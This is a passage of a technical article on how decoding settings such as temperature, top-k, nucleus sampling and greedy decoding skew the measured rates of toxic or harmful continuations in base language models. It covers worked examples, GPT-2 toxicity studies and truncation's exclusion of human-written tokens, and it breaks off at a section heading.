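# How decoding and sampling settings distort the continuation rates of base language models

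## How a decoder turns a model's probabilities into text

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a passage, computes how probable each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is as the next one. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, with the sole task of predicting what comes next. A base model is a language model after this first phase and before any training to act as an assistant. The chat products that most people know have had further training, which changes the probabilities.

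Researchers study base models partly to find out what they have learned from human writing. They may measure how often a model continues the opening of a story with violence, or an account of a quarrel with a reconciliation. A continuation rate is the share of continuations of a prompt, or of a set of prompts, that a judge (a person or another program) puts in a given class. A decoder produces these continuations by picking one fragment of text after another based on the model's probabilities. Most decoders alter those probabilities before picking, so the continuation rate depends on the decoder as well as the model, and published work does not always let readers separate the two effects. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, observed that most studies of social bias in generated text used a software library's default settings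 or named a decoder without much discussion, and that some omitted the decoding details.

### Tokens and the chain rule

The fragments are tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them or more. For a prompt $x$ the model computes one real number $z_v$, the logit, for each token $v$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

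$$P(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. Every token therefore has a probability above zero, even if it would make no sense in that position. Researchers call the few most probable tokens the head of the distribution and the many improbable ones the tail.

The probability of a longer continuation $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

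$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If "door" has probability 0.2 after a prompt, and "opened" has probability 0.5 after the prompt and "door", the continuation "door opened" has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The model can therefore assign a probability to every possible text without listing any of them. A list would be impossibly long. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly $10^{470}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000.

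### The model's own rate and plain sampling

Let $C$ be a class of continuations, for example all those that a judge would call harmful. The model's own rate for that class is the total probability that the unmodified model gives to its members:

$$R_C(x)=\sum_{y\in C}P(y\mid x)$$

The sum covers every wording, so a threat the model could phrase in a thousand ways gets the combined probability of all thousand. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), a paper on measuring how unsure a model is, uses the same sum to give a probability to a meaning instead of a sentence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar quantity, the elicitation probability of a query, as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour. That chance depends on the distribution the outputs are sampled from, so it equals the model's own rate only if the decoder leaves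 the probabilities unchanged.

Nobody can compute the sum directly, but plain sampling estimates it. It draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, draws the second token from the new probabilities, and repeats this until it reaches an end-of-text token or a length limit. It leaves the probabilities unchanged, with temperature 1, no truncation and no penalty. The chance that it produces a particular text $y$ is the product of the chances of its tokens, which by the chain rule equals $P(y\mid x)$. Aboulalaâ notes that this is the only one of the usual decoding rules that produces an exact draw from the model.

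If each sampled continuation scores 1 when it belongs to $C$ and 0 otherwise, the expected score of one sample is the sum of $P(y\mid x)$ over all $y$ in $C$, which is $R_C(x)$. The average score of $n$ samples has the same expectation, so it is an unbiased estimate of $R_C(x)$. For independent samples from one prompt, its standard error is $\sqrt{R_C(1-R_C)/n}$. At a true rate of 75%, a hundred samples give a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. Rare classes need far more samples. At a true rate of 1%, a hundred samples have a 37% chance of containing no example. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have such small but non-zero probabilities of a harmful output, including queries that a model refuses most of the time.

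The argument assumes that a judge sorts the texts correctly and that the continuation stops at a fixed length. A sample of twenty tokens, for example, would end before a harmful turn in the third paragraph.

### The common decoders

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

$$y_t=\arg\max_v P(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. It involves no chance, so it gives one text per prompt. The token it picks is the mode of the next-token distribution, but it may have only a small share of the total probability.

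Temperature sampling still draws at random, but divides every logit by a positive number $T$ first:

$$P_T(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}=\frac{P(v\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

The right-hand form is easier to work with. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and a temperature of 2 takes its square root, and the results are then rescaled to add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 does the reverse. As $T$ approaches zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, and as $T$ approaches infinity, all tokens become equally probable. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature, as a low-compute substitute for retraining, can only sharpen or flatten the existing ranking.

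Truncation sets the probability of low-ranked tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If $S$ is the set of tokens that the decoder keeps, and $Z=\sum_{u\in S}P(u\mid x)$ is their combined probability, then

$$P_S(v\mid x)=\begin{cases}P(v\mid x)/Z & \text{if } v\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In top-k sampling, $S$ contains the $k$ most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, it is the smallest set of most probable tokens for which $Z\ge p$. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced nucleus sampling because a fixed $k$ suits some contexts and fails in others. After some openings, dozens or hundreds of nouns would do equally well, and a small $k$ excludes most of them. When one or two tokens hold nearly all the probability, a large $k$ admits unsuitable tokens, and rescaling then raises their probabilities.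 The nucleus includes more tokens when the probability is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, count roughly a dozen truncation rules in use and show that most of them keep every token above some cutoff in the probability ranking and differ only in where they place the cutoff.

Beam search looks for a whole continuation with a high probability by extending a fixed number of the most probable partial texts in parallel. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that already appear in the text.

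People use these devices to make sampled text more readable. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of drawing at least one of them over 500 tokens is then $1-0.97^{500}$, which is almost 1, and all the later text has to continue from it. Holtzman and colleagues found that plain samples from GPT-2 Large, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, often drifted into incoherence, and they attributed this to the low-probability tail. But making text more readable doesn't ensure that the truncated distribution still has the right share of harmful text.

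### One prompt, sixteen words

Suppose that after some prompt only sixteen next words are possible. One is harmless and has probability 0.25, and the other fifteen are harmful and have probability 0.05 each. The model's own harmful rate is $15\times0.05$, or 75%.

Greedy decoding takes the harmless word, since no other single word is as probable, and it does so every time. The harmful rate is 0%. (With only one word to choose, beam search would return the same one.)

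Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. The harmless word gets $0.25^2=0.0625$ and each of the fifteen harmful words gets $0.05^2=0.0025$, for a harmful total of 0.0375. The harmful share is therefore $0.0375/0.1$, or 37.5%, half the true 75%. Temperature 2 raises the harmful share to 87%.

Top-k sampling with $k=5$ keeps the harmless word and any four of the harmful ones, which are equally probable. Those four have a combined probability of 0.20 out of the 0.45 retained, so the harmful rate is 44%.

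Nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps words until their probabilities add up to 0.9. Here it keeps the harmless word and thirteen harmful ones, so the harmful rate is $0.65/0.90$, or 72%.

Developers often combine settings, and by convention they apply temperature before truncation. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek reports temperature 0.6 with $p=0.95$ for its model. Applied to the sixteen words, these settings give a harmful rate of 49%.

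If we swap the labels, so that the single word with probability 0.25 is harmful and the other fifteen are harmless, the model's own harmful rate is 25%. The probabilities and the decoders are unchanged, but every setting that understated the harmful rate before now overstates it.

| Decoder | One harmless word, fifteen harmful | One harmful word, fifteen harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (the model's own rate) | 75% | 25% |
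| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 87% | 13% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 44% | 56% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 72% | 28% |
| Temperature 0.6, then nucleus, p = 0.95 | 49% | 51% |

Decoders act on the size of individual probabilities and have no access to the labels. Low temperature and truncation both move probability toward the largest ones, so a class concentrated in a few probable wordings gains share from a class spread over many improbable wordings. This can happen even when the spread-out class starts with most of the probability. In both versions of the example, the group of fifteen holds three quarters of the probability before these settings are applied and less afterward.

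Under truncation, the rate of a class becomes its share of the probability in the retained set, so it rises if that share is larger than its share of the whole distribution. Differentiating the temperature formula shows that a slight cooling from $T=1$ raises the rate of a class exactly when the average log-probability of its tokens, weighted by their probabilities, exceeds that of the tokens outside it. In the example, cooling raises the rate of the single word because its log-probability, $\log 0.25$, exceeds the average for the other fifteen, $\log 0.05$.

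### Concentrated and scattered classes in real models

Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, measured such a shift in how models complete ambiguous sentences, a question unrelated to harm. They gave the small version of GPT-2 twenty sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract", where "the contract" can be the object of "understood" or the subject of a new clause ("the contract would be changed"). In their main experiment they drew a hundred plain samples per opening and used a grammatical parser to sort the completions. Under plain sampling, 27% of completions had the new clause. The figure fell to 24% with nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, to 22% at $p=0.6$, and to 23% at temperature 0.6. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it fell from 19% to 14% at temperature 0.6.

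These shifts are small, but they go in the same direction at every setting and in both networks. If each setting used as many completions as the main experiment, chance alone would move a figure by about one point. That makes the drop from 27% to 22% hard to attribute to chance, while the drop to 24% is less certain. A plausible reason for the shifts is that a full stop or a comma is enough to settle the object reading, whereas the new clause needs a verb and many verbs would fit.

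The concentration of a class depends on wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines multiple-choice questions, where researchers commonly take the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. "Computer" and "PC" may express the same idea in a given context, but they split that idea's probability, so a different idea with only one usual name can receive the highest probability.

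When a model refuses a request, its probability tends to be concentrated on a few opening words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave 91 refusals to a set of harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I". Lowering the temperature makes such an opening more likely, and raising it makes the opening less likely. On requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the others refused in different words. Raising the temperature had little effect on prompts whose greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples for those prompts at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model.

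### Longer texts and sets of prompts

A decoder applies its rule at every token, so small changes accumulate. Suppose a text has twenty positions where the next word is either one harmless word, with probability 0.9, or one of ten harmful words, with probability 0.01 each. A judge marks the text as harmful if it contains any harmful word. The model's own harmful rate is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Top-k sampling with $k=5$ lowers it to 58%, and temperature 0.5 lowers it to 2.4%. Nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ lowers it to 0% because it keeps only the harmless word at each position, although the same setting moved the rate by less than three percentage points in the sixteen-word case.

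Khanbayov and Kurban show that truncation at a single step can move no rate by more than $1-Z$, the probability that the decoder discards. On the sixteen words, top-k discarded 0.55 and moved the harmful rate by 0.31, while the nucleus rule discarded 0.10 and moved it by 0.03. Over a long text, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. A decoder that keeps 95% of the probability at each of a hundred steps produces the same text as plain sampling in only 0.6% of cases, even if both use the same random draws wherever they can, so the bound allows a shift of up to 99 points.

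The actual effect can be much smaller. On mathematics and science questions, Khanbayov and Kurban compared pairs of truncation rules whose texts nearly always diverged. In the eight pairs for which they measured both quantities, the difference in accuracy was at most 2.4% of what the bound allowed. Different texts often belong to the same class, so the size of a distortion can't be determined from the settings alone and has to be measured for the class in question.

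Rescaling at each step can also change the relative probabilities of the texts that remain after tokens are removed. Suppose the first word is A or B, each with probability 0.5. Only one second word can follow A, while ten equally likely words can follow B. The model therefore gives the text starting with A a probability of 0.5 and each text starting with B a probability of 0.05, a ratio of ten to one. Top-k sampling with $k=5$ removes five of the texts starting with B and doubles the probability of each of the other five, so the ratio falls to five to one. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares this usual, local rescaling with global rescaling, which removes the same texts but rescales only once, over all complete texts. Global rescaling would have kept the ratio at ten to one.

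A better model does not solve this problem. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) uses artificial languages whose next-token probabilities are known exactly, so there is no training error. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the original language. Any other temperature makes the next-token distribution more peaked or more even than in that language.

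Studies usually average over many prompts, and greedy decoding also restricts the rate for each prompt to 0 or 1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, plotted the success rates of four models on individual test questions, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all the curves either started at 1 at temperature zero and declined as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a peak at some positive temperature and then declined. Greedy decoding can therefore give a rate of 0 on a question that the model solves in a fair share of samples at a higher temperature.

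These rounding errors only sometimes cancel out across prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of giving the right answer varies evenly between 0 and 1. The average score is one half with both plain sampling and greedy decoding. If the probability instead varies evenly between one third and 1, the average is two thirds with plain sampling but three quarters with greedy decoding, because the right answer has a probability above one half on three quarters of the questions. The same arithmetic applies when answers are classed as harmful or harmless instead of right or wrong. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends taking more samples per question or using the next-token probabilities directly.

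### Three rates to keep apart

A tilt is a measured excess of harmful or of prosocial continuations over a stated baseline, and the baseline decides what the excess means. The rate in decoded text is what an experimenter counts. The model's own rate is what plain sampling estimates. The frequency in human text is how often people's own writing continues such a prompt in the given way. The three stand in a simple relation:

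$$\text{decoded}-\text{human}=(\text{decoded}-\text{own})+(\text{own}-\text{human})$$

The first bracket is the error from the decoder and the second is the error from the model, and they can have opposite signs. Suppose 60% of human continuations of the sixteen-word prompt are harmful. The model's own rate of 75% is then 15 points too high. But an experimenter who samples at temperature 0.5 would measure 37.5% and report that the model's rate is 22.5 points below the human rate.

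The human frequency is hard to determine. Aboulalaâ distinguishes the unknown probability distribution of the language, the frequencies in the training corpus, and the model that developers fit to the corpus. By design, the training objective imposes an unlimited penalty on a model that gives zero probability to a text in the corpus, but no direct penalty for giving probability to texts outside it. Models therefore spread some probability over text that nobody would write, and Aboulalaâ interprets truncation as a correction for this.

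Truncated text may therefore resemble human writing more closely than plain samples do. Holtzman and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2 using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Plain samples had a higher perplexity than human text, and nucleus sampling could match the human value. That is a reason to use nucleus sampling when the goal is human-like text. But perplexity reflects only the average probability of the words, so a decoder could match the human value and still get the share of insults or kindnesses wrong.

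In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) checked how closely a base model's probabilities match its corpus. Izzo used the Pythia models, a research family with up to 12 billion parameters and public training text, and counted which tokens follow a given string in that text. The match was almost perfect for 20% of the strings in a sample balanced by string length and frequency. For these strings, the model's probability for any class of next tokens differed from the rate in the corpus by at most 0.56 percentage points. Most of the strings with the closest match were templates and computer code with only one possible continuation.

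Some of the worst mismatches came from strings that occur only once or twice in the corpus, where the corpus frequency is mostly chance. But Izzo also found large mismatches for strings that occur more than ten thousand times. Among these, the mismatch was larger for strings with more varied continuations in the corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model, and smaller for longer strings. The largest models in the family had faulty starting values, which may have worsened their fit somewhat. The opening of a story also allows many continuations, so the model's rate for a continuation may be a poor guide to how often people would write it. That frequency has to be counted from human continuations.

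## GPT-2 toxicity on story prompts and on toxic prompts

In the sixteen-word example, the same settings lowered or raised the harmful rate, depending on which words were harmful. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured both effects in GPT-2 Large. Looser sampling settings made its stories more toxic and its continuations of offensive sentences less toxic.

### The experiment

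Xu and colleagues gave both GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and CTRL (1.6 billion parameters) two sets of 5,000 prompts. The story prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit such as "Write a happy story about a dog". The toxic prompts were the 5,000 highest-scoring ones in RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings from web pages that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. One opening is "The men started swearing at me, called me".

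For every prompt and decoder setting, the model wrote one continuation of up to 200 tokens. Xu and colleagues scored the toxicity of each continuation without its prompt and averaged the 5,000 scores. They varied the temperature, top-k's $k$, nucleus sampling's $p$ and the number of beams in beam search, keeping the temperature at 1 when they varied the other three. Plain sampling is the baseline for the other settings.

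The scores came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues point out that its developers calibrated the score, so a score of 0.3 should mean a 30% chance that the text is toxic. If that holds, the average score estimates the continuation rate for toxic text. But the developers trained the scorer on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so it may not be calibrated on fiction, where a villain may make a threat. Miscalibration would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison of two decoders on the same prompts.

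### Opposite trends on the two sets

On the story prompts, a higher temperature raised the average toxicity of both GPT-2 and CTRL, and Xu and colleagues report the same for a larger $k$. With nucleus sampling, toxicity changed little as $p$ rose to about 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, then increased.

The trends reversed on the toxic prompts, where the settings closest to plain sampling gave the least toxic text. Beam search, which Aboulalaâ describes as approximating the mode of the whole sequence, raised toxicity markedly, and adding more beams raised it further.

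Low temperature and truncation therefore understated the toxicity of GPT-2's stories and overstated that of its replies to offensive openings. An experimenter who used only the story prompts might conclude that these settings make GPT-2 safer, while one who used only the toxic prompts might conclude the opposite.

Xu and colleagues print exact averages for three top-k settings of GPT-2 Large, with scores multiplied by 100:

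| Top-k setting | Story prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 21.56 | 49.17 |
| k = 20 | 20.60 | 48.03 |
| k = 40 | 20.89 | 46.98 |

The toxic-prompt averages fall at each step, consistent with the reversed trend. The story averages drop by about one point between $k=10$ and $k=20$ and then regain less than a third of that drop, so the reported rise with $k$ must come from values of $k$ outside this range.

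Chance could explain the story figures, which are compatible with a slight dip or no change. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two independent averages of 5,000 scores would have a standard error of at most about 0.8 points on the story prompts and 1.0 on the toxic prompts. The 2.2-point drop on the toxic prompts is more than twice that maximum. Text at $k=10$ was also more repetitive than at $k=40$, which may have affected its scores.

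The prompts affected toxicity far more than $k$ did. Switching from story prompts to toxic prompts raised average toxicity by 26 to 28 points, while quadrupling $k$ changed the average for either set of prompts by about two points at most.

### Toxic words in the tail or in the head

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to where toxic words rank in the model's predictions. After an innocuous story idea, the most probable next words are ordinary, and insults and obscenities are mostly in the tail, so truncation removes them and a low temperature makes them rarer. After "called me" in a sentence about men swearing, insults are among the most probable words, so the same settings discard harmless alternatives and give their probability to the insults.

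This fits the late rise in toxicity under nucleus sampling. With $p=0.9$, the decoder discards the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold roughly a tenth of the probability. If toxicity stays level as $p$ rises to 0.9 and increases above that, toxic words must make up a larger share of that tenth than of the rest.

Truncation can lower a rate further than it can raise it. A decoder that keeps a share $Z$ of the probability can multiply the rate of a class at one step by at most $1/Z$, which is 1.11 when $Z$ is 0.9, but it can also remove the class entirely. If toxic words make up 1% of the least likely tenth of the probability and 0.2% of the rest, at every step of a 200-token text, plain sampling produces at least one toxic word in 43% of texts, and nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ does so in 33%. If toxic words instead make up 1% of the most likely nine tenths and 0.2% of the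 rest, plain sampling produces one in 84% of texts and nucleus sampling in 87%. Nucleus sampling can therefore remove a good deal of toxicity on mild prompts while adding little on toxic ones.

Another experiment in the study separately checks this explanation. Xu and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 Small on toxic text generated by GPT-2 Large. At each step, they took GPT-2 Large's $k$ most probable tokens and chose among them using the toxic copy's probabilities. On story prompts, average toxicity was 24.0 with $k=10$ and 27.7 with $k=40$, compared with 59.2 when the toxic copy's whole vocabulary was available. Apparently, most of the words needed for toxic stories were not among GPT-2 Large's top forty. On toxic prompts, the average was already 58.0 with $k=10$.

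The contrast arises partly because an insult in a story makes further insults more probable, moving them toward the head of the distribution. Whether a word is in the head or the tail therefore depends on the text before it. A decoder that blocks the first insult in a story may also prevent several later ones, whereas a toxic prompt already contains an insult before decoding starts.

This explanation does not easily account for why Xu and colleagues list relatively high toxicity among the drawbacks of beam search for creative writing. If toxic words are in the tail after story prompts, a search for probable text should avoid them. But searching over whole sequences can produce different text than cutting off the tail one token at a time, so the position of toxic words at a single step may not be enough to predict how toxic beam search's output will be.

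Xu and colleagues recommend $p$ of 0.8 or 0.9, or $k$ between 20 and 40, for creative writing, because these settings produce text with low toxicity and repetition, and with perplexity and word frequencies similar to those of human text. However, $p=0.8$ would be a poor choice for measuring how toxic GPT-2's own stories are, because it cuts off the part of the distribution in which toxicity rises.

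### Does GPT-2 amplify its training data?

Xu and colleagues also scored 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens from WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The average was 0.133, and GPT-2's stories scored higher under all the common decoders they tried. In their introduction, they treat this as confirming that language models amplify the toxicity of their training data, but in their results they mention only a possible risk.

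To find the cause, they compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability GPT-2 gives it. The two were closely correlated ($r=0.9617$), but GPT-2's distribution was flatter. It gave common tokens somewhat too little probability, which would leave more for rare tokens, including toxic words. Random sampling would then pick toxic words more often than people wrote them.

But a flatter distribution can't explain the whole gap. Top-k sampling with $k=10$ keeps only the ten most likely tokens at each step, and GPT-2's stories still averaged 0.216, which is 0.083 above WebText. If excess probability in the tail had caused the gap, removing the tail should have closed most of it.

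The correlation is also weak evidence about toxic words. The plot that shows the flattening covers only the 200 most frequent tokens, most of which must be function words and punctuation. Xu and colleagues also found that, before any retraining, GPT-2's average token probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with token frequencies in the toxic text they used to train the toxic copy. A model can therefore match the word frequencies of a fairly clean corpus and a very toxic one almost equally well, because both consist largely of the same common words.

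The average also depends on which text positions it covers, and the paper does not specify them. If a model had learned its corpus perfectly, its next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in the corpus, would equal the corpus's token frequencies. An average over positions in generated stories would not equal those frequencies, because stories use words in different proportions from news articles. Flattening would therefore be a fault in the model only if the averaged positions came from WebText.

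The larger problem is that the baseline of 0.133 describes web pages in general, while GPT-2 was continuing story ideas. Stories contain quarrels, crimes and characters who swear, so a writer following a story prompt would not produce the same mixture of genres as WebText. In terms of the three rates, Xu and colleagues subtracted the wrong human frequency. Some or all of the difference they found could be a difference between fiction and the web.

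Evidence from books supports this. Gehman and colleagues generated text from five models without any prompt and found that GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, reached high toxicity scores after fewer samples than the others. They linked this to high toxicity in its training corpus. *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that older children's stories by human writers scored as more toxic than modern ones, and that stories from the base models OPT and LLaMA scored close to the older group. The models' stories therefore showed excess toxicity relative to modern stories, but little relative to older ones.

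#### What a matched baseline would be

A matched test for stories would compare plain samples from the model with human stories written for the same 5,000 prompts and cut to the same length. Any difference in toxicity would then reflect the model rather than the decoder or the genre. Reddit users have already written stories for these prompts. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) pairs such stories with ones that GPT-3.5, a chat model, wrote for the same prompts. It compares their emotional tone and portrayal of characters and finds the machine stories more positive, but it does not show how toxic a base model's stories are.

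The same version of the scorer should rate both sides of a comparison, because the Perspective API changes over time. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) rescored all the methods they compared in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Even a single version may treat human and machine text differently. When Gehman and colleagues judged samples by hand, they agreed with the scorer on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2 texts. Such a difference could account for part of a gap as small as 0.08.

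Comparing model and human continuations of the same prompts can still mislead if the prompts were chosen by the toxicity of the human text. Gehman and colleagues built their benchmark by drawing equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity and splitting each sentence in half. Toxicity was usually confined to one half, so a toxic opening did not make the human ending more toxic (the correlation was −0.08). The human endings had an average toxicity of 0.38, far above that of ordinary web text. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, notes that this way of choosing sentences explains why human continuations score so high after mild openings. A model that continued those openings with the toxicity of ordinary web text would misleadingly appear less toxic than human writers. Story prompts avoid this problem as long as they are not chosen by the toxicity of the stories people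 wrote in response.

The claim that a model amplifies its corpus can also be tested without prompts. If GPT-2 starts from an empty context, its samples should resemble WebText, so they can fairly be compared with random WebText passages. Gehman and colleagues found that 33% of sets of 25 such samples from GPT-2 Small contained at least one with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. That corresponds to about 1.6% of individual samples, whereas 4.3% of WebText documents reached the same score. The samples were at most 20 tokens long and came from nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$, both of which probably lowered the 1.6% figure. The comparison shows no sign of amplification, but a fair test would need samples drawn without nucleus sampling and passages of equal length.

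*Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared the unprompted output of DeepMind's Gopher models with their training data and concluded that the models do not amplify the data's toxicity. When prompted, the larger Gopher models followed the prompt's toxicity more closely than the smaller ones. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) gave models the openings of posts from a Taiwanese forum and found that their continuations were less toxic than the original posts.

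These studies used other models and other kinds of text, so they do not refute the claim about GPT-2's stories, but they make it unlikely that amplification is a general rule. Xu and colleagues showed that GPT-2's story continuations score higher for toxicity than web pages, but how they compare with human stories remains unknown.

### Newer base models

Newer base models also show the effect of the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports a toxicity probability of 98.75% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts and 20.33% on non-toxic ones, with similar figures for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The paper describes this measure as an average score, but on toxic prompts it exceeds the reported expected maximum score of 0.84, so it is more likely the share of prompts or outputs above a threshold. The study did not vary the decoder.

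Saglam and Kalogerias came closer to the conditions of the older experiment. They tested GPT-2 Large and the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, generating three 20-token continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1. On a "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, mean toxicity was 0.50 for GPT-2, 0.48 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.28 for Qwen. On the mostly neutral prompts of the BOLD benchmark, all four models scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

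Gehman and colleagues selected the challenging prompts because all five of their older models, including a GPT-2, produced at least one highly toxic continuation of each. A high score for GPT-2 is therefore partly a result of the selection. The scores for Llama and Gemma are more informative because neither model was used to select the prompts.

Temperature 0.1 is close to greedy decoding, so if the pattern from GPT-2 holds, these averages overstate the newer models' own toxicity on the challenging prompts and understate it on the neutral ones. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran GPT-2 and Qwen at temperature 1, but they sampled 25 continuations per prompt instead of three and reported maximum scores but not means. With these settings, the share of challenging prompts on which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation rose from 64% to 99%.

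The extra draws alone could produce such a rise. If each continuation had a 30% chance of being toxic, three draws would include a toxic one 66% of the time, and 25 draws would almost always include one. The figures therefore do not show whether temperature 1 makes the average continuation more toxic, less toxic or neither. The paper's separate sweep of seven temperatures, from 0 to 1, tests the output of its detoxification method, not that of the unmodified models.

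Other recent work leaves the same gap. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2 Small's continuations of non-toxic prompts scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but for this baseline they used only nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ at temperature 1. *Decoding Decoded* (2025) varies decoder settings across open models for both news and fiction, but focuses mainly on text quality.

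*DecodingTrust* (2023) tests two chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 1,200 highly toxic prompts with four prompt templates, using both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with $p=1$, which removes no tokens. Greedy decoding gave a higher toxicity score in six of the eight combinations of model and template, a lower score in one, and the same score in one. The differences were at most 0.03. The direction agrees with GPT-2's behaviour on toxic prompts, but effects this small in two chat models are weak evidence about base models.

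*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which also concerns models trained to follow instructions, warns that greedy decoding hides every harmful output except the most probable one. GPT-2's results on toxic prompts show why that exception matters. The reversal is still a prediction for newer base models. Testing it would require equal numbers of plain and truncated samples from the same model, on both mild and toxic prompts.

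## How much human-written text truncated sampling cannot produce

The tail that made GPT-2's stories more toxic also contains many words that people choose in ordinary writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how many there are.

### Counting the excluded words

Their method needs no generated text. A model reads a human-written passage and, at each position, computes the probabilities of the next token from the human text so far. The experimenter applies a truncation rule to those probabilities and checks whether the retained set $S_t$ contains the token $x_t$ that the writer actually chose. If it does not, a decoder with that rule could not have written the token there. The exclusion rate is the share of such tokens in a passage of $T$ tokens:

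$$R_{\text{excl}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[x_t\notin S_t]$$

Suppose a writer continued "The cellar smelled of" with "turpentine", which the model ranks sixtieth. Top-k sampling with $k=50$ can never produce that word here, while plain sampling occasionally does.

Garcés Arias and colleagues applied this to 5,261 English texts: 1,947 samples of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports. They used five base models, GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B, and averaged the results. Top-k sampling excluded almost 50% of the writers' tokens with $k=1$, which amounts to greedy decoding, 18% with $k=10$ and 8% with $k=50$. Nucleus sampling excluded 8% with $p=0.9$ and 4% with $p=0.95$. At $k=10$, the share excluded was highest for Wikipedia articles (20%) and lowest for news reports (16%).

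Most of the writers' tokens were easy to predict. The median rank was between 1 and 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155, depending on the corpus, because a minority of tokens ranked very low.

Even if truncation excludes only a small share of tokens, it can make nearly every long passage impossible to generate. If it excluded each token independently at a rate of 8%, only 1.5% of 50-token passages would contain no excluded tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide.

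Truncation mainly excludes content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with $k=10$ excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". With $k=50$, it excluded 24% and 2.7%. Threats, insults and offers of help depend mostly on content words, so truncation most affects the words that a judge of harm or kindness would look at. But the analysis did not separate harmful words from harmless ones, so it can't show which kind truncation removes more often.

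### Probability floors

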